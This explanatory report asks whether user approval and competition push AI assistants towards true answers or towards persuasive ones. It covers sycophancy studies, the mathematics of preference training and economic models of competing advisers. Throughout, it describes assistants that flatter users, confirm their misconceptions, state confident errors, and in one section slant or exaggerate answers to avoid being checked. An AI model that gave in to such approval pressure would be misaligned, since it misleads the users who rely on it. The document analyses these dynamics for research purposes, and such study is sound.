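# Does competition for user approval select AI answers for truth or for persuasiveness?

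## What it means for approval to select an answer

The companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely on people's reactions to decide which answers are good. Paid raters compare answers during training, members of the public vote on them at ranking websites, customers choose one assistant over another, and search engines and social feeds promote the pages that people click. All of this makes well-liked answers more common, but not necessarily true ones, because people can like an answer without knowing whether it is true.

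In an experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used two possible answers to a user who writes that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and asks what the assistant thinks. One answer agrees, and claims that most people believe otherwise only because NASA's cameras have filters that turn the sun white. The other reads, in full, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The short, hedged answer is correct, and the fluent, agreeable one is wrong. The sun looks white from above the atmosphere, and it looks yellow from the ground because the air scatters blue light.

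A voter who knows the physics, or looks it up, will pick the short answer. A voter who does neither can judge only the prose, which favors the long answer. Voting for the long answer is also partly a reasonable preference for an explanation, since the short answer gives none.

### Terms

Approval is any signal that a person liked an answer, such as a vote, a rating, a click, a purchase or a return visit. Selection is any process that makes approved answers, models or pages more common or more visible. Accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true, which has to be judged by something other than approval. Arena, the company behind a widely used public chatbot leaderboard, started measuring both approval and accuracy in July 2026. Users still vote for the answer they prefer, but for a sample of comparisons Arena also splits each answer into individual claims and uses search programs to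 estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The approval and accuracy scores correlate only weakly.

Persuasiveness is how far an answer moves people to believe it or choose it, whether or not it is true. A good explanation of why the sun looks yellow from the ground is persuasive, so persuasiveness is not in itself a fault. A confident error is a false claim stated without the doubt that would warn the reader, like the story about the camera filters. Arena's accuracy score targets such errors. An answer that makes no checkable claims isn't penalized, and it beats an answer whose claims are false on the whole.

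In this report, sycophancy means leaning towards what the user already believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence warrants. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) sets a strict test for one part of this. It counts repeating a user's false claim as sycophantic only if the same model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. Otherwise, the model may lack the fact. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes answers with no false statements, such as groundless praise or silence about a user's mistake. Neither definition counts warmth or genuine agreement. The literature contains rates of sycophancy measured under both definitions, and rates under one are not comparable with rates under the other.

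### Where selection acts

Approval selects answers most directly in preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company adjusts a model to produce answers people prefer. It also works through leaderboards such as Arena's, where a user sees answers from two unnamed models and picks one. Arena had more than 82 million such votes by June 2026. Approval also operates in the market, where users subscribe, cancel or switch, and in feeds and search engines, whose ranking systems determine which pages people see.

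These places overlap. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that chat products now often show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Some companies use those clicks in training, and others use them only to compare models. Lambert also describes less direct signals of a user's opinion that a company could use, such as asking for the answer again, closing the tab or typing something angry.

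It may matter who gives the approval. Hired raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, whereas voters on a leaderboard or in a product judge answers to their own, and may hold a misconception that the correct answer contradicts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that training on votes from the people who wrote the questions therefore yields more sycophantic models than training on votes from independent raters, but they did not test this.

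Optimising a model for approval is also different from competition between suppliers, though discussions often merge the two. A monopolist could train its only assistant on thumbs-up clicks and still get every distortion that such training introduces. Companies could also compete on price, speed or measured accuracy without training on user votes. When competing companies do train on approval, competition might make matters worse, because users can leave an assistant that corrects them for one that agrees. It might also help, because two assistants that disagree about the colour of the sun give the user a reason to look it up.

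### How preference training works

Preference training can happen without a competitor. The company has a language model that already follows instructions write two answers to the same prompt, then asks a rater which is better, and repeats this many thousands of times. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one, and that both may be wrong.

Next the company fits a preference model to these choices. This is a second model, usually a language model with a modified last layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

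P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. The chance that A wins is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the score only if it affected the raters. In the preference model that Anthropic used in training Claude 2, that effect was sometimes too weak. Sharma and colleagues tested the model on 266 misconceptions, and for 95% of them it scored the agreeable falsehood higher than the bare correction.

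In the last step the company trains the original model to write answers that score well. If it pursued the score alone, the model would drift into text unlike anything the raters had seen, where the preference model's numbers mean little, or it would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

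The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two are identical. The weight β sets how much the movement costs. Most implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026, according to Lambert. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show the derivation of the best possible solution to this problem, which earlier researchers had already worked out:

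new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Training reweights the answers the model could already give. It multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and grows faster when β is small. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to build a method that trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model, and in the ideal case gives the same result.

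### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody measured them. Suppose that a rater sees two answers, one correct and plain, the other wrong and appealing. With probability c, the check rate, the rater finds the error and picks the correct answer. A rater who does not find it picks the wrong answer with probability p. The correct answer's win rate, its share of the votes, is then

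w = c + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Let c be the share of raters who catch the error and vote for the correct answer, and let p be the share of the other raters who vote for the appealing answer. The correct answer wins more than half the votes only if c is above 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 0.65, that threshold is about 0.23. The correct answer then wins 54.5% of the votes when c is 0.30, but 41.5% when c is 0.10.

The threshold rises with p. If the wrong answer has no extra appeal (p = 0.5), the correct answer wins as long as some raters check. If the wrong answer fools every rater who doesn't check (p = 1), the correct answer wins only when more than half of them check. The correct answer can therefore win even when most raters don't check, provided that the wrong answer is only mildly more attractive.

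Training turns a small lead into a large one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of w corresponds to a score difference of log(w/(1 − w)). Put that into the solution above, and the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one change by a factor of

(w / (1 − w)) ^ (1/β)

With β = 1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the correct answer exactly as often as raters voted for it. With β = 0.1, the factor is raised to the tenth power. The trained model then gives the correct answer about 86% of the time if the check rate was 0.30, and about 3% of the time if it was 0.10.

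| Check rate c | Win rate w of the correct answer | Its share after training, β = 0.5 | Its share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 41.5% | 33% | 3% |
| 0.20 | 48.0% | 46% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 54.5% | 59% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 67.5% | 81% | 99.9% |

As the check rate rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the votes barely change, but the trained model goes from mostly wrong to mostly right. An auditor who had only the votes would see two sets of raters, both nearly balanced.

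The result also depends on how often the model answered correctly before training. At a check rate of 0.10 and β = 0.1, a model that started out correct 90% of the time would give the correct answer about 23% of the time after training, while one that started at 99.9% would still give it about 97% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the shift shrinks towards zero when the starting model almost never produces the agreeable falsehood, because training then has little to amplify.

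Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Users visibly checked a fact in 8.7% of them and questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8%. Neither figure is c, because people also check in another window or already know the answer, and because a conversation contains many claims, of which a user might check only one. In the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some respondents said they always check, while one said they hardly ever do because the output is "usually pretty accurate."

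Whether a user checks an answer probably depends more on knowledge of the subject than on general diligence. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 real conversations in which users had chosen between answers. Most of the answers made no factual claims, but nine of the twelve that did had at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most errors. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. That user would presumably have a high check rate on comics and a low one on, say, sugar intake, one of the topics the models got wrong.

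### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the true answer is plain and the false one is charming. Real models can produce many answers to a question, including correct ones that are well explained, and a single good one can change the outcome. If an agreeable falsehood beats nine out of ten possible corrections 60% of the time but loses to the tenth 99% of the time, it wins 54% of the votes on average. Training still makes the falsehood less likely, because the tenth correction scores so high that its probability rises sharply. Shapira and colleagues show formally that agreement can win a majority of votes without becoming more common, because rare but lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. This only helps if the starting model writes that tenth correction often enough for it to be sampled and reinforced in training.

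The example also treats c and p as independent, but they may well be connected, since polish could discourage checking. In Anthropic's sample, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude was producing a document, an app or some other finished piece of work. Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question output that looks finished, but also that they may have tested the work elsewhere, or that facts may have mattered less to the task. If the first explanation is right, a more fluent falsehood gains approval through both p and c.

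The preference model in the example learns the exact win rate for this one pair. A real model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and has to generalise from them. It may learn a rule of thumb such as "agreement is good" and apply it to questions where raters would have voted for the correction. Optimising hard against an imperfect score also leads to what Lambert calls over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. One of his examples is long, confident-sounding text that scores well but is no more helpful.

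The tenth-power effect is an idealisation because it describes the exact optimum, which actual training doesn't reach with limited model capacity and a limited budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise treats the exponential formula as an idealised form of this kind of training. The direction of the shift is therefore more reliable than the 86% or 3% figures.

Companies do not rely on approval alone, either. Lambert describes preference training alongside a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the result, for example by running the model's code against tests. Where such a check exists and covers what matters, c is close to 1 and charm does not raise the reward. Such checks exist for much of mathematics and programming, but mostly not for questions like whether a business plan is any good.

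The example contains only one model, so the user cannot switch to a more flattering competitor, and no competitor's answer can reveal the error.

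## What economic models predict about competing advisers

Economists modelled competing advisers, including lawyers, drug companies, newspapers and forecasters, long before chatbots existed. Their models differ on whether rivalry helps the person making the decision. In some, rivals expose each other's omissions until all the relevant information is revealed. In others, rivals compete to confirm what the audience already believes, or to sound surer than they are.

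"Competition" in this literature can also mean either competition between points of view or competition between firms. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, start from the old proposition that beliefs converge to the truth when people hear and defend more points of view. They point out that market competition between media firms is several steps removed from this. A juror hears both sides, but a newspaper reader may buy only one paper and never see the reports in other papers that could correct it. Someone who asks only one AI assistant is in the same position as that reader.

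### Rivals who can hide evidence but not forge it

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot fake one. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed, but is generally not enough if she is not.

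A used-car dealer shows why a sophisticated buyer may not need competition. Suppose the dealer holds an inspection report with a grade from 1 to 5, and can show it or keep it in the drawer. A sceptical buyer reasons that a dealer with a 5 would show it, so silence means 4 or lower. But then a dealer with a 4 gains by showing it too, and so on down, until silence can only mean a 1. Everything comes out with a single dealer. A naive buyer takes silence to mean an average car, so a dealer with a 2 keeps quiet and sells it at the price of a 3. A rival who had a copy of the report could protect her, provided that the rival gains from showing it. If in every possible state of the world some party wants the truth known, then full revelation is the only equilibrium, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) note in *Competition in Persuasion*. (An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing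 only their own behaviour.)

The model's result depends largely on its ban on forgery. The false story about NASA's camera filters could not occur in this model, because nobody could produce a document that proves it. An assistant's answers resemble the inspection report only where somebody can check them. For a question like whether a business plan is good, it is also unclear which rival would gain from the truth.

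In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, each adviser chooses a public test, such as a clinical trial, and everyone sees the result. They find that competing advisers are guaranteed to reveal at least as much as colluding ones, whatever the advisers want, if and only if each adviser can, given what the others reveal, bring about any feasible, more informative outcome alone. The condition is sufficient because if colluding advisers would reveal more than the competitors do, at least one adviser must prefer the collusive outcome. That adviser could have produced it alone, so the competitors were not in equilibrium.

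In their example of a market that fails the condition, two companies each sell a drug that works for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance that it works is above 0.5. Each company can show every patient whether its own drug works for them, or show nothing. If neither discloses, each sells to 25% of patients. If both disclose, each sells to 34%, because some of the choosy patients now buy. But if only one discloses, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. This is because most of the patients who always buy learn that the disclosing company's drug fails for them, so they take the other one. Each company therefore sells more by disclosing nothing, whatever its rival does, and the patients learn nothing. If each company could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

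Both cases apply to AI assistants. Any assistant can discuss general facts, such as the colour of the sun, so a rival can supply what another leaves out. But each company knows more than its rivals about where its own assistant tends to guess. Like the drug company that disclosed alone, a company whose assistant flagged every uncertain answer could lose users to a competitor whose assistant was wrong just as often but sounded more confident.

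Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a similar problem in breaking news. Two outlets can publish immediately from public information, or check first and publish later. Checking gives the public better information, but how long it takes reveals whether an outlet has good reporters, and in the example three in four outlets do not. If each outlet cares mainly about whether consumers will think it is better than the other, both publish immediately, although they would have chosen to check if they had decided together.

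Fiercer competition can also lead firms to reveal more information. *Attraction versus Persuasion* (Au and Whitmeyer, 2018) models firms that advertise how much a consumer will learn from a visit. These firms provide full information if their products are good enough on average or the competition is fierce enough. Consumers know how informative each firm will be before they choose which to visit, so being informative attracts customers.

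Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can drown out another by sending many useless messages, and that the audience can process everything without effort. These assumptions seem weaker for AI than for clinical trials, because fluent text now takes almost no effort to produce but still takes time to read. Their result also only compares competition with collusion. If every adviser prefers to reveal little, there can be an equilibrium in which they reveal little even when they compete.

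### Assistants whose biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this way of thinking to AI companies directly. A user, whom they call Alice, must choose an action a, and the right choice depends on a fact y that she doesn't know. Several AI providers know more about it than she does. Alice gets utility u(a, y) from her action, and provider i gets U<sub>i</sub>(a, y), which may be quite different. No single provider has to share her aims. Instead, the model requires that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to hers. There must be non-negative weights w<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every fact

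| w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(a, y) + … + w<sub>k</sub>U<sub>k</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

All such mixes together form the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so the condition requires Alice's utility to be within ε of that hull, up to a constant.

Their main example is a doctor who consults medical assistants, each of which wants good treatment but also prefers the drugs of the company that made or sponsored it. To illustrate how the biases cancel, suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to the doctor and drug B 0.5, and each maker gains an extra 0.3 when she prescribes its own drug. Maker A values the two drugs at 0.9 and 0.5, and maker B at 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.75 and 0.65, each 0.15 above the doctor's own valuation, so ε is zero even though both assistants are badly biased.

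The biases cancel only because one maker's gain is the other's loss. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which earns neither maker a bonus, the average with equal weights is tilted by 0.15 towards prescribing something, and the best choice of c still leaves an ε of 0.075. A bias that all the providers share doesn't cancel. If every AI company gains when users spend more time with its kind of product, adding another such company doesn't offset that shared bias.

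When the condition holds, competition protects Alice. In any equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching to the policy that is best for her, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities either. That average tracks Alice's utility to within ε, so she could gain at most 2ε from the switch, which means she is already within 2ε of the best she could get. This argument requires her response to be the same whichever provider switches, and the paper's three results ensure this in different ways.

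The simplest version assumes that Alice talks to all the providers and that a perfectly aligned assistant could have taught her exactly which action is best. In every equilibrium, she then does as well as she would with that assistant, apart from a loss of at most 2ε. In a more forgiving version, she reports her honest estimates in each round and picks better actions more often, but doesn't always pick the best. She still does nearly as well as possible if her information and the assistant's overlap in a suitable way, for instance because both saw noisy versions of the same signal. This guarantee is weak in practice. One of its error terms bounds how far off her estimates can be, and the formula requires more than a trillion rounds of conversation to reduce that term to 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations might do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

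In the version closest to the actual market, Alice evaluates every assistant and then uses only the one that serves her best, as an employer might before signing a contract. The 2ε guarantee then holds without any assumption about how information is distributed. A provider could win her business by offering the ideal policy, so she can do badly in equilibrium only if no provider wants her to do well, which the mixing condition rules out.

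Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the human, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned assistants. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. On film ratings by real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the kind of mix. A simple average of the assistants, however, did worse on the film ratings than the best single assistant. These experiments support the claim that random errors cancel, but they have little bearing on commercial motives, which need not be random.

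One counterexample in the paper shows that having several assistants is different from having assistants that compete. A judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' aims add up exactly to hers. Suppose each lawyer picks the strategy that would be best if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor always claims guilt, which gives her no information. The defence lawyer claims innocence for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody without listening. If the lawyers respond to each other, she gets the full 2. So consulting two assistants may not help much if each company designed its assistant as though it were the only one.

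The theorems also assume that Alice draws the right conclusions from what she hears, or can measure how well each assistant serves her. The worked example with the check rate dropped this assumption. If she instead measures her satisfaction at the end of the conversation, a provider can win her by raising it, and the argument does not link her satisfaction to the quality of her decisions. Collina and colleagues also assume that providers care about what Alice does, and contrast this with debates in which each side only wants to win. A company that depends on subscriptions may be more like the debaters.

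### Assistants that know who is asking

Alice is a single user with a single set of aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a follow-up by Collina, Goel and colleagues (February 2026), covers many users who want different things. It compares personalised assistants, which can follow a different policy for each user, with anonymous ones, such as a model that anyone can download, which treat all users alike.

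When assistants are personalised, every user still does about as well, in every equilibrium, as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information all the providers share. This result requires that each provider's aims split into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's utility be close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her.

Anonymous assistants can fail completely under the same condition. In one version of the paper's example, provider 1 gains 0.25 if user 1 acts on the truth and 0.75 if user 2 stays ignorant and takes a safe default option. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. Whatever a provider reveals reaches both users, so a provider that tells the truth gains 0.25 and gives up 0.75. Both stay silent, and both users get almost nothing, though either provider could have told them what they needed to know. If the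 providers could talk to the users separately, each would inform the user it wants informed. To protect users of anonymous assistants, the paper assumes a stronger condition, that each provider's aims are a weighted mix of the users' aims, along with some further assumptions. In the paper's test on opinion-poll data, the errors in fitting the stronger condition were roughly 40% larger than for the weaker one.

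The users in this model have different goals, and personalisation helps because a provider can serve each goal separately. An assistant that remembers its user also learns her beliefs, including the false ones. Whether she benefits from that depends on what she rewards.

### Readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. Newspapers can do this without lying outright. A Harvard Magazine article, also titled *The Market for News*, describes their hypothetical pair of stories about the same unemployment figures. One cites an economist who laments the government's failed policies, while the other reports that the rate "inched up" by 0.2 percent and cites a strategist who thinks this is good for share prices.

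A simple calculation shows why competition doesn't remove the slant. Suppose the facts point to d and a reader believes b. Her dislike of a report is its squared distance from d plus k times its squared distance from b. The report she likes best then lies a fraction k/(1 + k) of the way from d to b, which is halfway if she cares equally about both distances. If a newspaper moves from her preferred point toward the facts, she likes it less, and a rival that stays at that point can win her over. A monopolist would also slant its reports, but could charge more for them.

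This matches what Mullainathan and Shleifer find for topics on which readers share a belief. Competition lowers newspaper prices, and all the newspapers slant the same way. On divisive topics, newspapers split the market and slant towards extreme positions, since two newspapers with opposite slants no longer have to compete for the same readers. A reader with access to all of them could still piece together an unbiased picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that accuracy generally depends more on the variety of readers' beliefs than on competition.

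Applied to assistants, the model predicts the worst outcome for misconceptions that nearly everybody holds. If most users think the sun is yellow in space, no company gains by correcting them. On contested questions, a newspaper can only slant its coverage towards the beliefs of a group, whereas a personalised assistant could slant its answers towards the beliefs of each user. Personalisation helped users in Collina and colleagues' follow-up, but it could mislead them here.

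The result depends on readers' taste for confirmation. If k, the strength of that taste, is zero, the preferred report is the truth. The model assumes the taste exists and works out the consequences, while experiments on whether users return to flattering assistants are evidence about the size of k. Mullainathan thought readers cared about accuracy. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), he said that what counts economically is "accuracy as judged by the consumer." This raises the possibility that readers want only accuracy but judge it badly.

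### Advisers who want to look competent

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) summarises a 2006 model by Gentzkow and Shapiro in which the audience doesn't know whether a source is good and treats agreement with its own prior belief as evidence of quality. This is sound reasoning. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a reader thinks A is 70% likely to be right. She should expect a perfect source to answer A 70% of the time, and a source that is right 80% of the time to answer A 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If she starts with even odds that the source is perfect, hearing A should raise her estimate to 53%, and hearing B should lower it to 44%.

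Now suppose the weaker source's evidence points to B, making B 63% likely, but answering B would hurt the source's reputation. The source gains by answering A if the reader never learns the truth. A becomes risky if she sometimes does, because a perfect source never errs, so a single exposed mistake would show her that this source is the weaker one. With these illustrative numbers, the source does better by honestly answering B once she learns the truth more than about 38% of the time. Rivalry might help by prompting her to check. Gentzkow and Shapiro later explored, in their 2008 essay, three ways that having more independently owned news firms can limit bias.

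Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993) is about employees whose managers judge their work subjectively, with no objective measure of it. Cheng and Reshidi consider it conceptually close to their own model because such evaluation gives the worker a reason to conform to the evaluator's opinion. If the evaluator compares the worker's report with her own impression, the worker does best by predicting that impression, even if he has no rivals. When he knows nothing about her impression, his best prediction is his honest estimate of the truth, since her impression is presumably related to the truth. Once he has a hint of what she thinks, his best report shifts towards the hint. A user who writes "the sun is yellow, isn't it?" has given such a hint and a hired rater usually hasn't, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users' own votes produce more sycophancy.

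Concern for reputation can also lead experts to exaggerate. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied experts whom an audience judges by comparing their reports with what happened. According to Cheng and Reshidi's summary of two papers from 2006, an expert has an incentive to exaggerate if she knows her own ability and the audience expects her to report her honest estimate. Experts who don't know their own ability make conservative forecasts.

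Forecasters have an especially strong incentive to exaggerate in a winner-take-all contest. Suppose two forecasters both know that rain is 70% likely tomorrow, and the prize goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what happens. If one says 70%, the other can say 71% and win if it rains, a 70% chance. The first forecaster's best reply is then 72%, and so on until both claim that rain is certain, even though they know it isn't. Neither gains by lowering their forecast at that point, because the lower forecast would win only if it stayed dry.

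The incentive to exaggerate weakens with more questions but strengthens with more contestants. Suppose 100 contestants forecast ten independent events, each 70% likely, and the lowest total squared error wins a prize. Ninety-nine contestants honestly say 70% each time, and one says 100% each time. The exaggerator has a worse expected score, but wins outright if at most one event fails to happen, which has a probability of about 15%. An honest forecast would have given that contestant a 1% chance of the prize. Exaggeration helps because only the winner gets a prize, even though everyone learns the truth about every event. If contestants were paid in proportion to their accuracy score, or entered a lottery in which their odds rose in proportion to it, 70% would again be the best forecast.

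Users who pick one assistant and ignore the runner-up create a roughly similar prize. The analogy is loose, since people choose assistants for much more than their forecasts, but it shows that finding out the truth afterwards does not always give assistants enough reason to be honest.

### Users who check what surprises them

Reputation can therefore produce either conformity or exaggeration. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, dated December 2026, which one occurs depends on how users check answers. No one in the model rewards agreement. A company advertises how well its assistant does on some tasks, such as graduate-level mathematics, and a user with a tax question doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable on taxes. The company wants her to believe it is, because she will leave once she is convinced that it isn't.

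Suppose she wants to know what a house is worth and expects 500,000 dollars, while the assistant's evidence points to 600,000. Because the evidence is noisy, an honest estimate moves only a fraction β of the way from her expectation to the evidence, and β is larger when the evidence is more precise. With the values from the paper's illustration, an assistant as good as advertised has β = 0.97 and answers 597,000. The assistant she is actually using has β = 0.3 on this topic, so its honest answer is 530,000.

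Before any question arrives, the company fixes a policy for turning the weaker assistant's estimates into answers. This is meant to resemble training, in which a company decides how a model will respond without seeing each question. The user knows the policy but not which kind of assistant she has. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to her expectation than the assistant's estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. In the example, 520,000 would be sycophantic and 550,000 exaggerated. After hearing the answer, she checks it with some probability, and a check reveals the true value.

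The company wants to keep her belief that the assistant is as good as advertised as high as possible, measured by the average logarithm of the odds. Cheng and Reshidi show that this is the same as minimising a loss with three parts:

loss = D<sub>KL</sub>(Q ‖ P<sub>H</sub>) + D<sub>0</sub> · E[α(|r|)] + (1/2v<sub>H</sub>) · E[α(|r|) · (r − t)²]

Here t is the assistant's estimate and r is its answer, both measured from the user's expectation. The probability that she checks an answer at that distance is α, and E is the average over all the estimates the assistant might form.

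- D<sub>KL</sub>(Q ‖ P<sub>H</sub>) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the weaker assistant's answers (Q) and the advertised assistant's answers (P<sub>H</sub>). Honest answers from a weak assistant cluster near what the user expected, and that clustering gives it away even if she never checks.
- D<sub>0</sub> · E[α(|r|)] is the price of being checked at all. Even an honest answer from the weaker assistant tends to land farther from the truth than the advertised assistant's would, and D<sub>0</sub> is the average damage per check.
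- The last part is the price of distortion. When a check comes, an answer that strays from the assistant's own estimate tends to land farther still from the truth. The penalty grows with the square of the distortion, and it is larger when v<sub>H</sub>, the advertised assistant's remaining uncertainty, is small.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company cannot affect the penalty for being checked and only has to trade off clustering against distortion. Stretching the answers slightly away from her expectation reduces the clustering penalty in proportion to the stretch. It also adds a distortion penalty, but this grows with the square of the stretch and is much smaller when the stretch is slight, so the company always gains from some exaggeration. Its best policy is to multiply every estimate's distance from her expectation by the same factor, which is above 1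 however often she checks.

| How often she checks | Stretching factor | Answer about the house (honest answer: 530,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.80 | 554,000 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.19 | 536,000 |
| Always | 1.06 | 532,000 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration, but Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes completely honest reporting the best policy. With constant checking and these values, the remaining distortion is small.

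Now suppose she takes expected answers at face value and looks harder at surprising ones. The chance of a check then depends on the answer, and the company can lower it by moving answers towards what she expects. A small move lowers that chance in proportion to its size, while the distortion penalty again grows only with the square of the move. With β at 0.97 and 0.3, D<sub>0</sub> is about 9.6, so a typical check divides the odds in the assistant's favour by roughly 15,000. The company therefore benefits from accepting a good deal of inaccuracy to avoid checks. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a check climbs from zero for a fully expected answer towards a quarter for a surprising one. The best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the assistant's estimates, those closest to the user's view. It exaggerates the remaining, most surprising ones, because the chance of a check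 has levelled off there and moving towards the user's view no longer lowers it much.

In the table, a user who checks a quarter of all answers, regardless of how surprising they are, gets mild exaggeration. A user who checks at most a quarter, and mostly the surprising ones, gets flattery most of the time. A survey that recorded only how often people check could not distinguish these two patterns.

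In the model, sycophancy also depends on the topic. It should be most common somewhere between topics where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised and topics where it knows next to nothing. When the assistant knows next to nothing, its honest answers would all match what the user already expects, so it has to spread its answers out around that expectation to look competent. Cheng and Reshidi cite a benchmark in which AI models gave in to a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This result fits the prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the AI models were less sure of the law.

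The model assumes that people check in this way. Doing so would not be rational for a user who only wants an accurate estimate, since a bold answer is more likely to come from the good assistant and so needs less checking. It can be rational if more surprising answers carry higher stakes. For example, an employee whose boss will blame her only for errors that made her depart from the usual practice has good reason to check any answer that departs from it. The model also includes no rival companies. Competition appears only as the reason the company cares about its reputation, so the model can't show whether a second assistant would make matters better or worse.

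### Where the two groups differ

In the optimistic models, the decision maker rewards advisers according to her actual outcomes. She can do this because she sees evidence that nobody can forge, draws the right conclusions from what she hears, or measures how well each assistant serves her before she picks one. In the pessimistic models she usually rewards a proxy: the pleasure of agreement for Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers, her own impression for Prendergast's manager, and apparent reliability in the reputation models. Even a reader who uses a sensible proxy and reasons correctly, like the one in the example with answers A and B, can give the weaker source a reason to mislead her.

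The groups also differ on whether the advisers' interests conflict in a useful way. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires that, for each truth, somebody gains from it coming out, and Collina and colleagues' result requires biases that cancel. When readers all share a belief, every newspaper has the same reason to slant in the same direction, including any new competitor. AI companies probably differ more in their politics and business partners than in their wish to keep users, so competition should do more to reduce bias towards one company's products than to reduce flattery.

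Better checking would make advisers more honest in some of the pessimistic models, but not all of them. It would do so for the source that has to choose between A and B, and nearly so for Cheng and Reshidi's company if the user checked unsurprising answers as often as surprising ones. It would not change the behavior of the two forecasters, who both claim to be certain even though they know everyone will see whether it rained.

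## How people choose between a correct answer and an appealing one

Economic models rest on assumptions about what users reward. Researchers can measure part of this by showing people two prepared answers and recording which one they choose. Such studies roughly indicate how often raters catch a false claim and how attractive it is to those who don't, both of which appear in the earlier worked example.

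### Agreement and truth in votes already cast

Sharma and colleagues started with 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training, in which crowd workers picked the better of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, funnier or closer to the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raises an answer's chance of being picked when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate test set, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

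Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of an answer being chosen. Truthfulness also helped, though perhaps less. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem. GPT-4 decided which answer was more truthful, and nobody checked the facts. The question about agreement also covered the user's preferences, so a meatless recipe for a vegetarian would count as a match. Users are also often right, and a good answer then agrees with them.

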